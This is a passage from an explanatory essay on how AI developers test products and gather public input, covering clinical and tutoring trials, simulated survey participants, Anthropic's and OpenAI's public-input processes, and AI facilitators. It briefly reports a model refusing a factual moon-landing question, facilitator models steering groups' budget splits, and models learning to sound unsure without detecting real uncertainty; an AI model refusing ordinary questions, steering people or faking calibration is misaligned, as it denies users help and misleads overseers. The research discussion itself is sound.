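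Even a week is a short time to study whether doctors gradually lose the ability to diagnose patients. Li and colleagues followed students for a term, but saw few classes use the tools for a second or third. To measure a slow loss of skill, researchers might give one group a tool for a year, take it away, and compare the group with people who had never had it. METR's experience suggests that the people who had come to depend on the tool would be the least willing to give it up for the test, and losing them from the study would make the harm look smaller.

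Dependence is also hard to infer from continued use. A student who returns to a tutor every week may have become unable to work alone, or may be studying more. Cheng and colleagues' experiments measured people's intention to return to a flattering chatbot, which is at most an early sign of dependence.

With longer studies, developers may have replaced the model before the results appear. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes rapid randomised trials run by practitioners. In its example, the trial compares pupils' usual revision with using Medly, an AI tutor that gives feedback on written answers to science exam questions. A school could repeat such a trial after each major change to the tutor, but short trials would still miss harm that takes years to develop.

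Li and colleagues' result may stay relevant for longer as new models appear, because they tested a way of introducing AI and let teachers improve their tools during the trial. The drawback is that nobody can say exactly which tool the trial tested.

### Choosing an outcome means choosing a goal

A trial in Kenya shows how much the result can depend on what researchers measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o for clinics run by the company Penda Health. It checks what a clinician enters in a patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

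*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study of the tool by Penda Health and OpenAI, reported that every clinician surveyed thought the tool had improved the care they gave. For the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues, three of whom worked for Penda Health, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visit.

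| Outcome | Result with the tool |
|---|---|
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | Odds 71% higher |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% of patients, against 2.0% without it |
| Patient satisfaction | No difference |
| Spending on antibiotics | About $0.15 less per patient |

Treatment failure included missed diagnoses, emergency care and return visits for unresolved symptoms. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show whether the tool reduced treatment failure.

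As in the Oxford trial, good advice did not always change what people did. Physicians reviewed the advice attached to 1,000 red signals and judged about 92% of it to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Improving how the advice is presented might therefore help patients more than improving the model.

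A health service might call the tool a success because it improved notes and cut spending, while a patient would probably care more about getting better. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet agreed on the best outcome for judging a general-purpose technology in a field as broad as primary care. Measuring one disease would leave out most of what the tool does. Deaths and hospital admissions matter most, but they are so rare that detecting a modest difference could take more than 100,000 patients. That makes it tempting to measure the quality of the notes instead.

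*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result from two Chinese hospitals. The chatbot, PreA, asked patients about their illness and wrote a report for the specialist. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients or their carers to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist as usual. PreA cut the average consultation from 4.41 minutes to 3.14. Patients who used it alone rated ease of communication 3.99 out of 5, against 3.44 for those who saw the specialist as usual.

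The hospital saved doctors' time, but patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so they spent longer in total describing their illness. They may have thought this worthwhile, since their satisfaction rose too. Specialists' ratings of how well the report helped coordinate care more than doubled, but the comparison report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any useful summary would have been rated higher.

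Tao and colleagues designed PreA with patients, carers, health workers and hospital managers, which they consider better than training a model on local medical conversations. They compared the two approaches in a simulation before the trial. *Accountability for large language models in health care* points out that this comparison was not randomised and can't show which part of the design made the difference. The trial itself shows that a chatbot designed this way helped, but it doesn't show that one designed without patients would have been worse.

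Even making a worker faster may not be the right goal. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records from 718 companies as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools made coding more productive, but the companies' software output rose by less. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision. The study was not a randomised experiment, but it suggests that a trial timing only the programmer could count work passed to colleagues as work saved.

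The clinical notes tool presents the same choice. Its maker could measure the minutes it saves doctors, the hospital could count complete records, and patients could ask how many notes contain a wrong dose. The daughter might want to know whether she can explain her father's tablets to him afterwards. Researchers can reduce the temptation to pick a flattering result by publishing their choice of main outcome before the trial, as Li and colleagues did. But a company that commits in advance to measuring minutes saved may still never find out whether the daughter understood the note.

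## Can a language model stand in for the people being asked?

To find out whether carers like the daughter understand its notes, the company would have to recruit some, pay them and wait for their answers. It would be quicker to have a language model play a carer, show it a note and ask what it would do about the tablets. Designers call these stand-ins simulated participants, or digital twins when each one imitates a particular person. Anthropic's AI interviewer was different, because real people answered its questions.

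The main attractions of replacing human participants with models are speed and cost. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that explored the idea. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned speed or scale, and eight mentioned cost. Other goals were to include a wider range of people (eight) and to spare participants from harm (six). *Simulating the Human in HCD with ChatGPT* (Schmidt, Elagroudy and colleagues, 2024) also suggests using models to represent people who are hard to recruit, such as immigrants without legal status who may not feel safe at a university. It argues that such people have often described their experiences on internet forums, so a model may have learned from their posts.

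The easiest method is to put a demographic description in the prompt, such as "answer as a 52-year-old woman who looks after her father". A persona adds detail, perhaps a paragraph about her job, habits and worries. A designer can invent it or a real person can write it. The method that takes the most work is to interview a real carer at length, give the model the transcript and tell it to answer as she would.

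### A thousand interviewed people

The best evidence in favour is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours on their lives and opinions. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

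People do not always give the same answers twice, so the second round gave the researchers a realistic target. In the first version of the study, simulations based on the interviews and run on GPT-4o matched 69% of participants' survey answers, while participants matched 81% of their own. The study's headline result of 85% is the first figure divided by the second, not the share of answers the simulations got right.

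In 2026 Park and colleagues reran the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5. They added a version that was also given the person's other survey answers, but never the ones it had to predict. The last column of the table shows each score divided by the participants' own score.

| What the model was given | Survey answers matched | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% | 76% |
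| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| (The same person two weeks later) | 79.5% | 100% |

The interviews clearly helped, although a few basic facts were enough to get 60% of the answers right. Claude did little better than GPT-4o when both had the interview, so the information a model has about a person may matter more than how capable the model is. A designer might not need two hours of material, since the score fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript.

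The simulations were much worse at predicting what people would do with money. In the games, participants made choices such as how much to share with a stranger. No simulation predicted these choices better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice, and interviews did not help. The simulated players were too inclined to maximise their own earnings.

The simulations also exaggerated the results of experiments. They ranked the five effects in roughly the right order of size, but even the version with the most information typically made them 4.9 times too large. The number of participants a trial needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect, so a designer who believed the simulation would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed (4.9² ≈ 24), for example 100 instead of 2,400.

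Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

### Groups described from outside

Few design teams will interview a thousand people before using a model. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested the cheaper method of naming a demographic group in the prompt. They expected two problems because of how developers train models. First, text on the web rarely states who wrote it, and a passage that mentions "a blind person" may well be by a sighted person, so a model may learn what outsiders think of a group instead of what its members think. Second, training rewards the most likely continuation, which favours typical answers over unusual ones.

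The researchers recruited 3,200 Americans and studied 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They asked nine open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. For each group they collected 100 answers at a time from its members, from outsiders imitating them and from each of four models, including GPT-4. They used six measures to test whether the models' answers were more like the members' or the outsiders'.

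On the question about what members' lives are like, each group had 24 comparisons, covering four models and six measures. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of the 24 for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 gave views on immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. The blind people in the Be My AI diary study wanted things like directions from where they were standing. A designer who consulted GPT-4 instead might have heard a lot about blindness without learning much about what to change in the app.

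The models' answers were also less varied than people's for almost every group and measure. In 100 attempts, GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on a rating scale. With more randomness in its output, GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as the participants'. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre in the prompt instead of "a Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, but not all the way. The models did not misportray groups in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

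Wang and colleagues ran these models in 2023, but predicted that newer ones would have the same problems if developers trained them in the same way. Park and colleagues' results partly support this prediction. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only basic facts about people, its answers to a question typically varied 70% as much as the people's own answers. When it had the interviews and survey answers, the figure rose to 87%.

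### Newer models and newer questions

Tests on unfamiliar questions have been less encouraging than Park and colleagues' survey results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

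| What the model was given | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Basic facts | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.75 is less impressive given that random answers scored 0.63, and the 500 answers added almost nothing to the basic facts. The correlation measures how well the twins could tell people apart. If every twin gave the average person's answer, accuracy might be fairly high, but the twins could not identify who wanted a feature and who would hate it. The twins' group averages weren't very good either. Peng and colleagues estimated that they were about as accurate as asking ten people.

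One likely reason for the difference is that Park and colleagues' interviews covered many of the same topics as the survey. The researchers acknowledge that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting answers about exercise. A designer with a new product usually asks about something no earlier interview covered.

The pattern is similar for opinion polls. The digital twins in Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were up to 12.8 points out on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models and more data did not help. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. But *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the American polling organisation Pew Research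 Center, also found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Part of the Pew report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

Current models predict the direction of a difference better than its size. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were given a few examples and then predicted which way a group's answers would differ. They were right 83% and 81% of the time, compared with 50% for predicting no difference. A system built for the purpose scored 84%. On questions kept out of that system's training, about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have had to move to another option to match the real results.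 Giving every group the national result would have meant moving 5.6%, so the simulation added fairly little.

### What an accurate simulation would still lack

Better models or longer interviews might fix all these errors, but Agnew and colleagues raise an objection that would remain even if a simulation predicted every answer perfectly. People take part in design partly so that designers have to respond to their interests and share power with them. A participant can withhold information, withdraw, complain or report a project to a regulator, and a simulation does none of this for them. A perfect simulation of UTOPIA's printers might have given the same advice about page make-up, but it would not have given their union any say over the system.

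Consent is a particular problem for digital twins. Park and colleagues' participants agreed only to academic use of their data, and the researchers have not released the interviews or used them commercially. These limits protect participants from some uses, but a twin can still answer a question that the real person would have refused. The model can also infer things the person never said. For example, a carer might be happy to discuss her father's tablets but not want anyone to estimate how much she resents looking after him.

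*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for involving people: it can produce better results, and it can be the right thing to do. An accurate simulation might serve the first purpose but not the second. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but similarly says that asking real people is a core part of what polling is for.

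Schmidt and colleagues reply that "involving the user is not an end in itself". They think designers should not waste people's time if a model can provide information of the same quality. This is convincing for small decisions, because nobody gains much power by reading 30 drafts of a questionnaire to find the confusing ones. It is much less convincing when interests conflict, as they do over whether a hospital should record consultations. Patients need to be able to refuse, so they still need to be asked even if designers know that most would agree.

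A team that doesn't use a simulation may not conduct good interviews instead. Delgado and colleagues studied projects that described themselves as participatory and found that teams short of time and money already used proxies, both human and algorithmic, to represent the people affected. A simulated carer might remind a team of something that a colleague guessing on carers' behalf would forget. But the team might also stop looking for real carers because it felt it had already consulted them.

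Schmidt and colleagues insist that designers disclose any simulation, and call it fraudulent to sell simulated surveys as real ones. They also point out that surveys on paid websites have problems too, such as that some "participants" may already be AI. Pew Research Center gives the example of someone who runs five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece, and earns $30,000 a month. Pew limits this incentive on its own panel by giving each member one account and, on average, fewer than two surveys a month.

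### Helping to make one's own stand-in

Agnew and colleagues suggest that substitution could become more legitimate if the people represented helped to set the agenda and supervised their substitutes. Guan, Giri and colleagues (2026) tried something related in *Leveraging Participatory Personas for Reflexive Co-design of Personalization in Large Language Models*, working with 38 young people, parents and youth care professionals on chatbots that support young people's well-being. They started with data-based personas, had participants help create personas of their own, and then interviewed them about what the chatbots should take into account.

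Participants wanted the chatbots to look beyond demographic and clinical labels to things like family relationships, daily routines and reading ability, and to keep updating what they know about each person. A persona described only as a "16-year-old with anxiety" would leave out most of these details, and even a detailed one would go out of date.

These findings are preliminary, and the researchers did not report whether a model given the personas would answer as young people do. So far, the personas have been useful because making them gave participants a way to explain what mattered to them. That benefit depends on involving real people, so it supports improving workshops more than replacing participants with a model. Participants would have more control if they could also correct a persona's answers, decide what designers may ask it and have it deleted.

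### Where simulated participants help

The evidence best supports using simulated participants before a study. A designer can check whether a survey question is ambiguous, rehearse an interview or collect possible objections, and then ask real people the improved questions. Stanford HAI describes such pilots as an inexpensive way to test assumptions, and an article from QUT, an Australian university, suggests using AI to decide where to direct scarce human effort. In the clinical notes project, simulated carers might raise 40 worries, and the team could then ask real carers which of these they have and what is missing from the list.

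Designers who want a wide range of ideas from a model do not need to have it imitate a race or gender. Wang and colleagues found that prompts with other details, such as a pet's name and a favourite meal, produced at least as wide a range.

Simulation can also stretch a small survey, but only if the twins resemble their originals closely enough. Suppose the company has interviewed a very large number of carers and made a twin of each. It puts a new question to 100 of the real carers and to all the twins. If those 100 carers' twins are keener on a feature than the other twins, the 100 carers are probably keener than average too, and the company can adjust its estimate downwards. If the correlation between people and their twins is r, the 100 real answers become worth about:

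100 / (1 − r²)

With Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.20, 100 real answers are worth about 104, so using the twins is equivalent to asking four more people. Park and colleagues' best simulations had a correlation of 0.86 on personality traits, which would make 100 answers worth about 384. The company can't tell beforehand which correlation its question will be closer to, but it can estimate the correlation from the 100 real carers' answers.

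The evidence does not support using simulations without those real answers to estimate how many people want something, to describe what a minority group needs or to predict how people will behave with a product. In the Oxford-led medical trial, simulated patients did not predict how poorly real people would do with the chatbots. Similarly, a simulated carer's perfect understanding of the note is weak evidence that the daughter will understand it.

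## How is public input turned into model behaviour?

A company that asks people what its model should do must then use their answers to change the model. When developers train on pooled ratings, the raters choose between responses but don't influence any written rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to let the public influence the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI compared the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with its Model Spec, and revised the Spec to address some of the disagreements.

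### A constitution written by vote

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the wording of the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that 1,002 adults took part, chosen to match the American population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with anyone, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not cover it.

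Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements because people in pilots without examples had been confused about what to write. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

The researchers then turned the votes into a model in five steps:

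1. They removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They also removed requests such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because new rules could not give the model that ability.
2. They ranked the remaining statements by a measure called group-aware consensus and kept the highest.
3. They merged similar statements, so an idea that ten people had submitted counted once.
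4. They reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. They trained a model with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model compare responses by written principles, so that its choices do much of the work of human raters.

Some of these steps change what people asked for. A participant who says that an AI should be respectful probably means a minimum standard, but the reworded rule only favours the more respectful of two responses, even if both are rude. The researchers also left the model to settle conflicts between rules. One of the public's rules favours clear and concise answers, while others favour presenting all sides, and nobody voted on which should take priority when a full answer would be long.

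### Counting votes by group

If the researchers had only counted votes, a large group could have imposed rules that a smaller one strongly opposed. Polis tries to prevent this by first sorting people into groups. It places people with similar votes near each other on a two-dimensional map and divides the map using k-means, which Clio also uses to group conversations. Anthropic's participants fell into two groups.

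For each statement, Polis then estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplies these chances together. The estimate for one group is:

(1 + agreeing votes) / (2 + all votes)

Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes prevents a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. If only one member of a group has voted on a statement, and agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1.

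Suppose there is a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and everyone votes on three rules.

| | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 76 | 2 | 78% | 77/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.13 |
| Rule B | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |
| Rule C | 40 | 10 | 50% | 41/82 × 11/22 = 0.25 |

Rule A has the most support but the lowest score, because almost everyone in the smaller group rejects it. That seems right if the rule would impose something on those 20 people, but less fair if they are blocking a rule that protects somebody else.

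Rule C shows a different problem. Suppose it says that a chatbot should tell carers which of a patient's medicines have changed. Half of each group have never looked after anyone, so they pass, and everybody else agrees. Nobody objects to the rule, but it scores only 0.25, because a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. A rule that meets a need few people share can therefore succeed only if other people vote for it too. They sometimes do, and the public's final rules included one about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities.

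Polis also forms the groups entirely from voting patterns, so they may not match the groups a designer is worried about. If blind participants voted like everyone else on most statements, Polis would spread them across both groups, and their shared objection to one rule would barely affect the rule's score.

Anthropic's cut-off was 0.723. With two groups, a statement equally popular in both needs about 85% agreement in each to reach it (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72), and one that everybody in the first group likes still needs about 72% in the second. The researchers chose this figure to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not for its fairness, because a similar length made the training more likely to work. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution and accepted public statements until they had the same number. The length of the company's own document therefore limited how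 much public input was included, and slightly more than half of the 275 statements were left out.

Participants mostly agreed. On a scale from 0 (everybody votes the same way) to 1 (an even split), the typical statement scored 0.25. Some of this agreement may have come from how general the statements were. Almost anyone can agree that an AI should be respectful, but PRISM's participants often disagreed about actual answers.

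### How the public's model differed

Huang and colleagues estimated that about half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. Anthropic had borrowed from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas most of the public's rules seemed to be original. The public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

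To see whether the rules mattered, the researchers trained two models on the same text, the same human feedback on helpfulness and the same practice prompts, changing only the constitution.

| | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score from human raters | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harm score from human raters | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

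The first three differences are negligible. The fourth is just large enough to be statistically significant, but Huang and colleagues call this score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model did better. The difference is small either way, since 22 points on the usual scale for such scores means raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time.

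The models differed most clearly on a test of social bias, in which a model answers questions without enough information and may fall back on stereotypes. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The rule about disabilities may explain that larger improvement, though the study did not test individual rules.

The public's model was also slightly worse at reproducing Americans' political opinions. Its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial model, which does not have to resemble the public, so this result need not count as a failure.

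The public's model answered questions of fact more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's rules refused to answer. The researchers had looked for prompts that would bring out such contrasts, so these examples show that the rules could change an answer, but not how often they did. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

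The public's constitution had much less effect on Anthropic's products. In its model card for Claude 3, a technical description published in 2024, Anthropic reported adding one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### How closely OpenAI's Spec matches people's preferences

OpenAI started with an existing document and asked where people disagreed with it. By February 2025, it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which it said had led to some changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives a fuller account. About a third of its participants lived in the United States, and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. Everyone had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

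Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, three written to cover a range of realistic opinions and one from GPT-4o. They explained their ranking, scored ready-made criteria and wrote criteria of their own.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking and told it to rank the same four responses accordingly. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about what a model may say, and concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

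The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI refers to "pairwise preferences", which suggests it counted pairs of responses. Four responses make six pairs, and random guessing would get half right. If the ranker's order is A, B, C, D and a participant's is B, A, C, D, they agree on five pairs out of six, or 83%. But they disagree about which response is best, which matters most when a chatbot gives only one.

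The ranker may also have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI warns that GPT-5 had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules, and that a different model might interpret the same rules differently. Having GPT-5 rank the responses without the Spec would be a useful check. If it still agreed with people nearly 80% of the time, the original figure would be weak evidence about the Spec.

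### Which changes OpenAI made

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in them, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported each one. The researcher's approach picked up subtler points. In one conversation, for example, the researcher saw that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated approach missed. However, this approach would be impractical with a million participants, because no researcher could read all their explanations.

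The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the main outcomes.

| What participants supported | OpenAI's decision | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic | Adopted | In the October 2025 Spec |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Still barred in the October 2025 Spec |
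| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | No launch date by September 2026 |

The adopted change was modest. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old wording already allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording makes clear that this applies to any politician, party or campaign. OpenAI distinguishes such clarifications, where the Spec's principles already matched what people wanted, from changes of principle. In its September 2025 change log, OpenAI also credits the study with improvements to the parts of the Spec on truthfulness and on the limits of what a model may produce.

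OpenAI had a serious reason for refusing tailored political content. Participants saw one conversation at a time, so they could not easily judge what would happen if millions of people requested such content. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a 41-year-old father who asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer general arguments and information relevant to his interests, but should not tailor its persuasion to him. If it did, anyone could get a message aimed at such a man by pretending to be him. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also prohibit campaign messages written for particular individuals or segments of voters, even if a human reviews them before they go out.

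The rule on targeted political persuasion is at root level, the highest in the chain of command. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change rules at higher levels, so the public has the least influence over the rules that neither operators nor users can override.

A company can defer a popular proposal indefinitely without rejecting it. LLMBase reports that OpenAI postponed allowing erotica because it wanted to do more research and product work first. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in Portuguese, reports that, a year later, OpenAI had repeatedly delayed a planned "adult mode" and no longer had a date for it.

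Since August 2025, no developer appears to have published another consultation that turned the public's answers into changed rules. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was still investing in collective alignment, but did not mention this work in its notes on the Spec updates of October and December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic reached far more people than either study did through its interviews with Claude users and its Public Record survey, but did not invite them to write or choose rules.

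### Asking for reasons

A vote on Polis shows that someone rejects a rule, but not why. One person might reject "The AI should never give medical advice" because she has no doctor nearby, and another because the rule is too vague to follow. Making the rule clearer could satisfy the second person but not the first.

For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to learn such reasons by holding focus groups with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. Participants discussed examples of what a language model might say, the researchers drew up rules from these discussions, and participants then reviewed the rules. Participants could therefore object if the researchers had misunderstood them, a chance that neither Anthropic's voters nor OpenAI's participants had. The focus groups can show why some Latino or African American participants want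 a rule, but they are too few to show how many others would agree.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to collect reasons from more people. They asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. A chatbot then interviewed each person about the reasons for their first answer. Someone who began with "tell her not to do it" might turn out to care most that the woman talks to people she trusts. The chatbot wrote a short description of this value for the participant to approve.

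Participants then read about someone who moved from acting on one value to acting on another in the same situation, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Each such judgement adds weight to an arrow between the two values, and the arrows form what the researchers call a moral graph. The values that most arrows point to become the guidance for that situation. Two people with opposite slogans about abortion can't both win a vote, but they may agree that helping a woman considering an abortion to think through her situation is wiser than giving her a slogan.

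About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not win. These figures are encouraging, but they measure how people felt about the process. The researchers did not train a model in this study, so the results can't show whether a chatbot guided by the graph would give better advice. The method also gives the interviewing chatbot a lot of influence, since it chooses the follow-up questions and words the values that everyone else votes on.

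### When an AI runs the discussion

Human facilitators are expensive, and several projects funded by OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme used language models to run discussions or summarise what people said. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a facilitator affects a group's decisions. In two experiments, 879 people worked in groups of three to divide a real budget of $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, the group discussed three charities by text for five minutes, and then each member proposed a division.

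In the larger experiment, with 675 people, every group had one round without a facilitator, one with a model that summarised the discussion and one with a model that looked for common problems, such as people agreeing too soon. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely, but they did change the split of money among the three charities. Compared with the round without a facilitator, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the model that looked for problems and 3.8 points lower with the model that summarised. An equal split would give each charity about 33%, so the larger drop is about a sixth of an equal share.

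Nobody had told the models to disfavour this charity. Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that facilitators often restated the divisions participants had proposed. An unusual suggestion could then become the number everyone else started from, or seem more official than it was. The analysis was exploratory, but the shifts for this charity were large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

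People nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. But it did not make participation more equal, and people sent slightly fewer messages with one (14 a round, compared with 15 without). Parisi and colleagues also report that participants trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitators influenced the outcome. A developer could therefore miss the influence of its own software if it judged its consultation by how fair people thought it was.

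The study didn't compare the model with human facilitators, who might steer groups just as much. Its groups also talked about charities for five minutes, which is very different from spending a day discussing rules for an AI. But the risk of steering may be greater in those longer discussions, because a developer could easily use its own model to lead a discussion about how that model should behave. A simple precaution would be to run some groups without a facilitator, or with another company's model, and check whether they reach different conclusions.

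People could also think a question through with a chatbot before voting, instead of with other people. The usual standard for informed opinion is a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answer a survey, read balanced material, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Meta used one in 2023 to ask 393 Americans about chatbots. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) took 65 proposals from this and three other deliberative polls. It had 4,088 Americans either discuss a set of the proposals with one of six models or, as a comparison, chat about travel.

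On average, talking with a model about the proposals moved opinions in similar directions to a deliberative poll, whereas talking with it about travel did not. But the polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, which the chatbots did not. People who talk only to a chatbot may learn many of the same facts and arguments without having to deal with anyone who disagrees, which is a considerable loss when the aim is to choose shared rules.

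### Between the answer and the trained model

Suppose the daughter had taken part in OpenAI's study and thought that a chatbot should admit when it can't tell which tablet is making someone dizzy. OpenAI chose all the prompts, so she could have expressed this view only if one of them raised a similar issue. If one did, she might have ranked a confident answer last and explained why.

Her explanation would concern one conversation, and somebody would have to turn it into a general rule. A researcher might write that models should express uncertainty about medicines, about health or about everything. All three rules would fit what she wrote, but the broadest might fill the model's answers with needless warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that the only way to be certain is to ask people about the proposed rule and its effects, and that it did not show participants its final proposals.

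At the review stage, OpenAI's staff weigh the proposal against safety policy, planned products and practical constraints. OpenAI says that people from several departments approve the final changes. She has no vote. The staff can spot dangers she could not, such as mass manipulation, but they also have commercial interests she does not share.

Even a rule that gets through all this may not change the model as intended. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) object that the effect of public input on a model is "neither guaranteed nor transparent", because it passes through complicated training or through analysis by another model. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind the document, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. It can accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, and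 it can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. It might learn to sound unsure whenever someone mentions tablets, without getting better at detecting when its answers are unreliable.

OpenAI has published a set of tests for how well its models follow the Spec, which can detect some of these failures. But a model could pass them all and still disappoint the daughter if the rule misstated what she wanted. To check the whole process, a developer could invite the original participants back, show them new answers to the same prompts from the old and new models without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer. If they saw no improvement, the developer could also show them the rule, which would help establish whether their wishes were lost in the drafting or in the training.

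## How much can participants change, and who decides?

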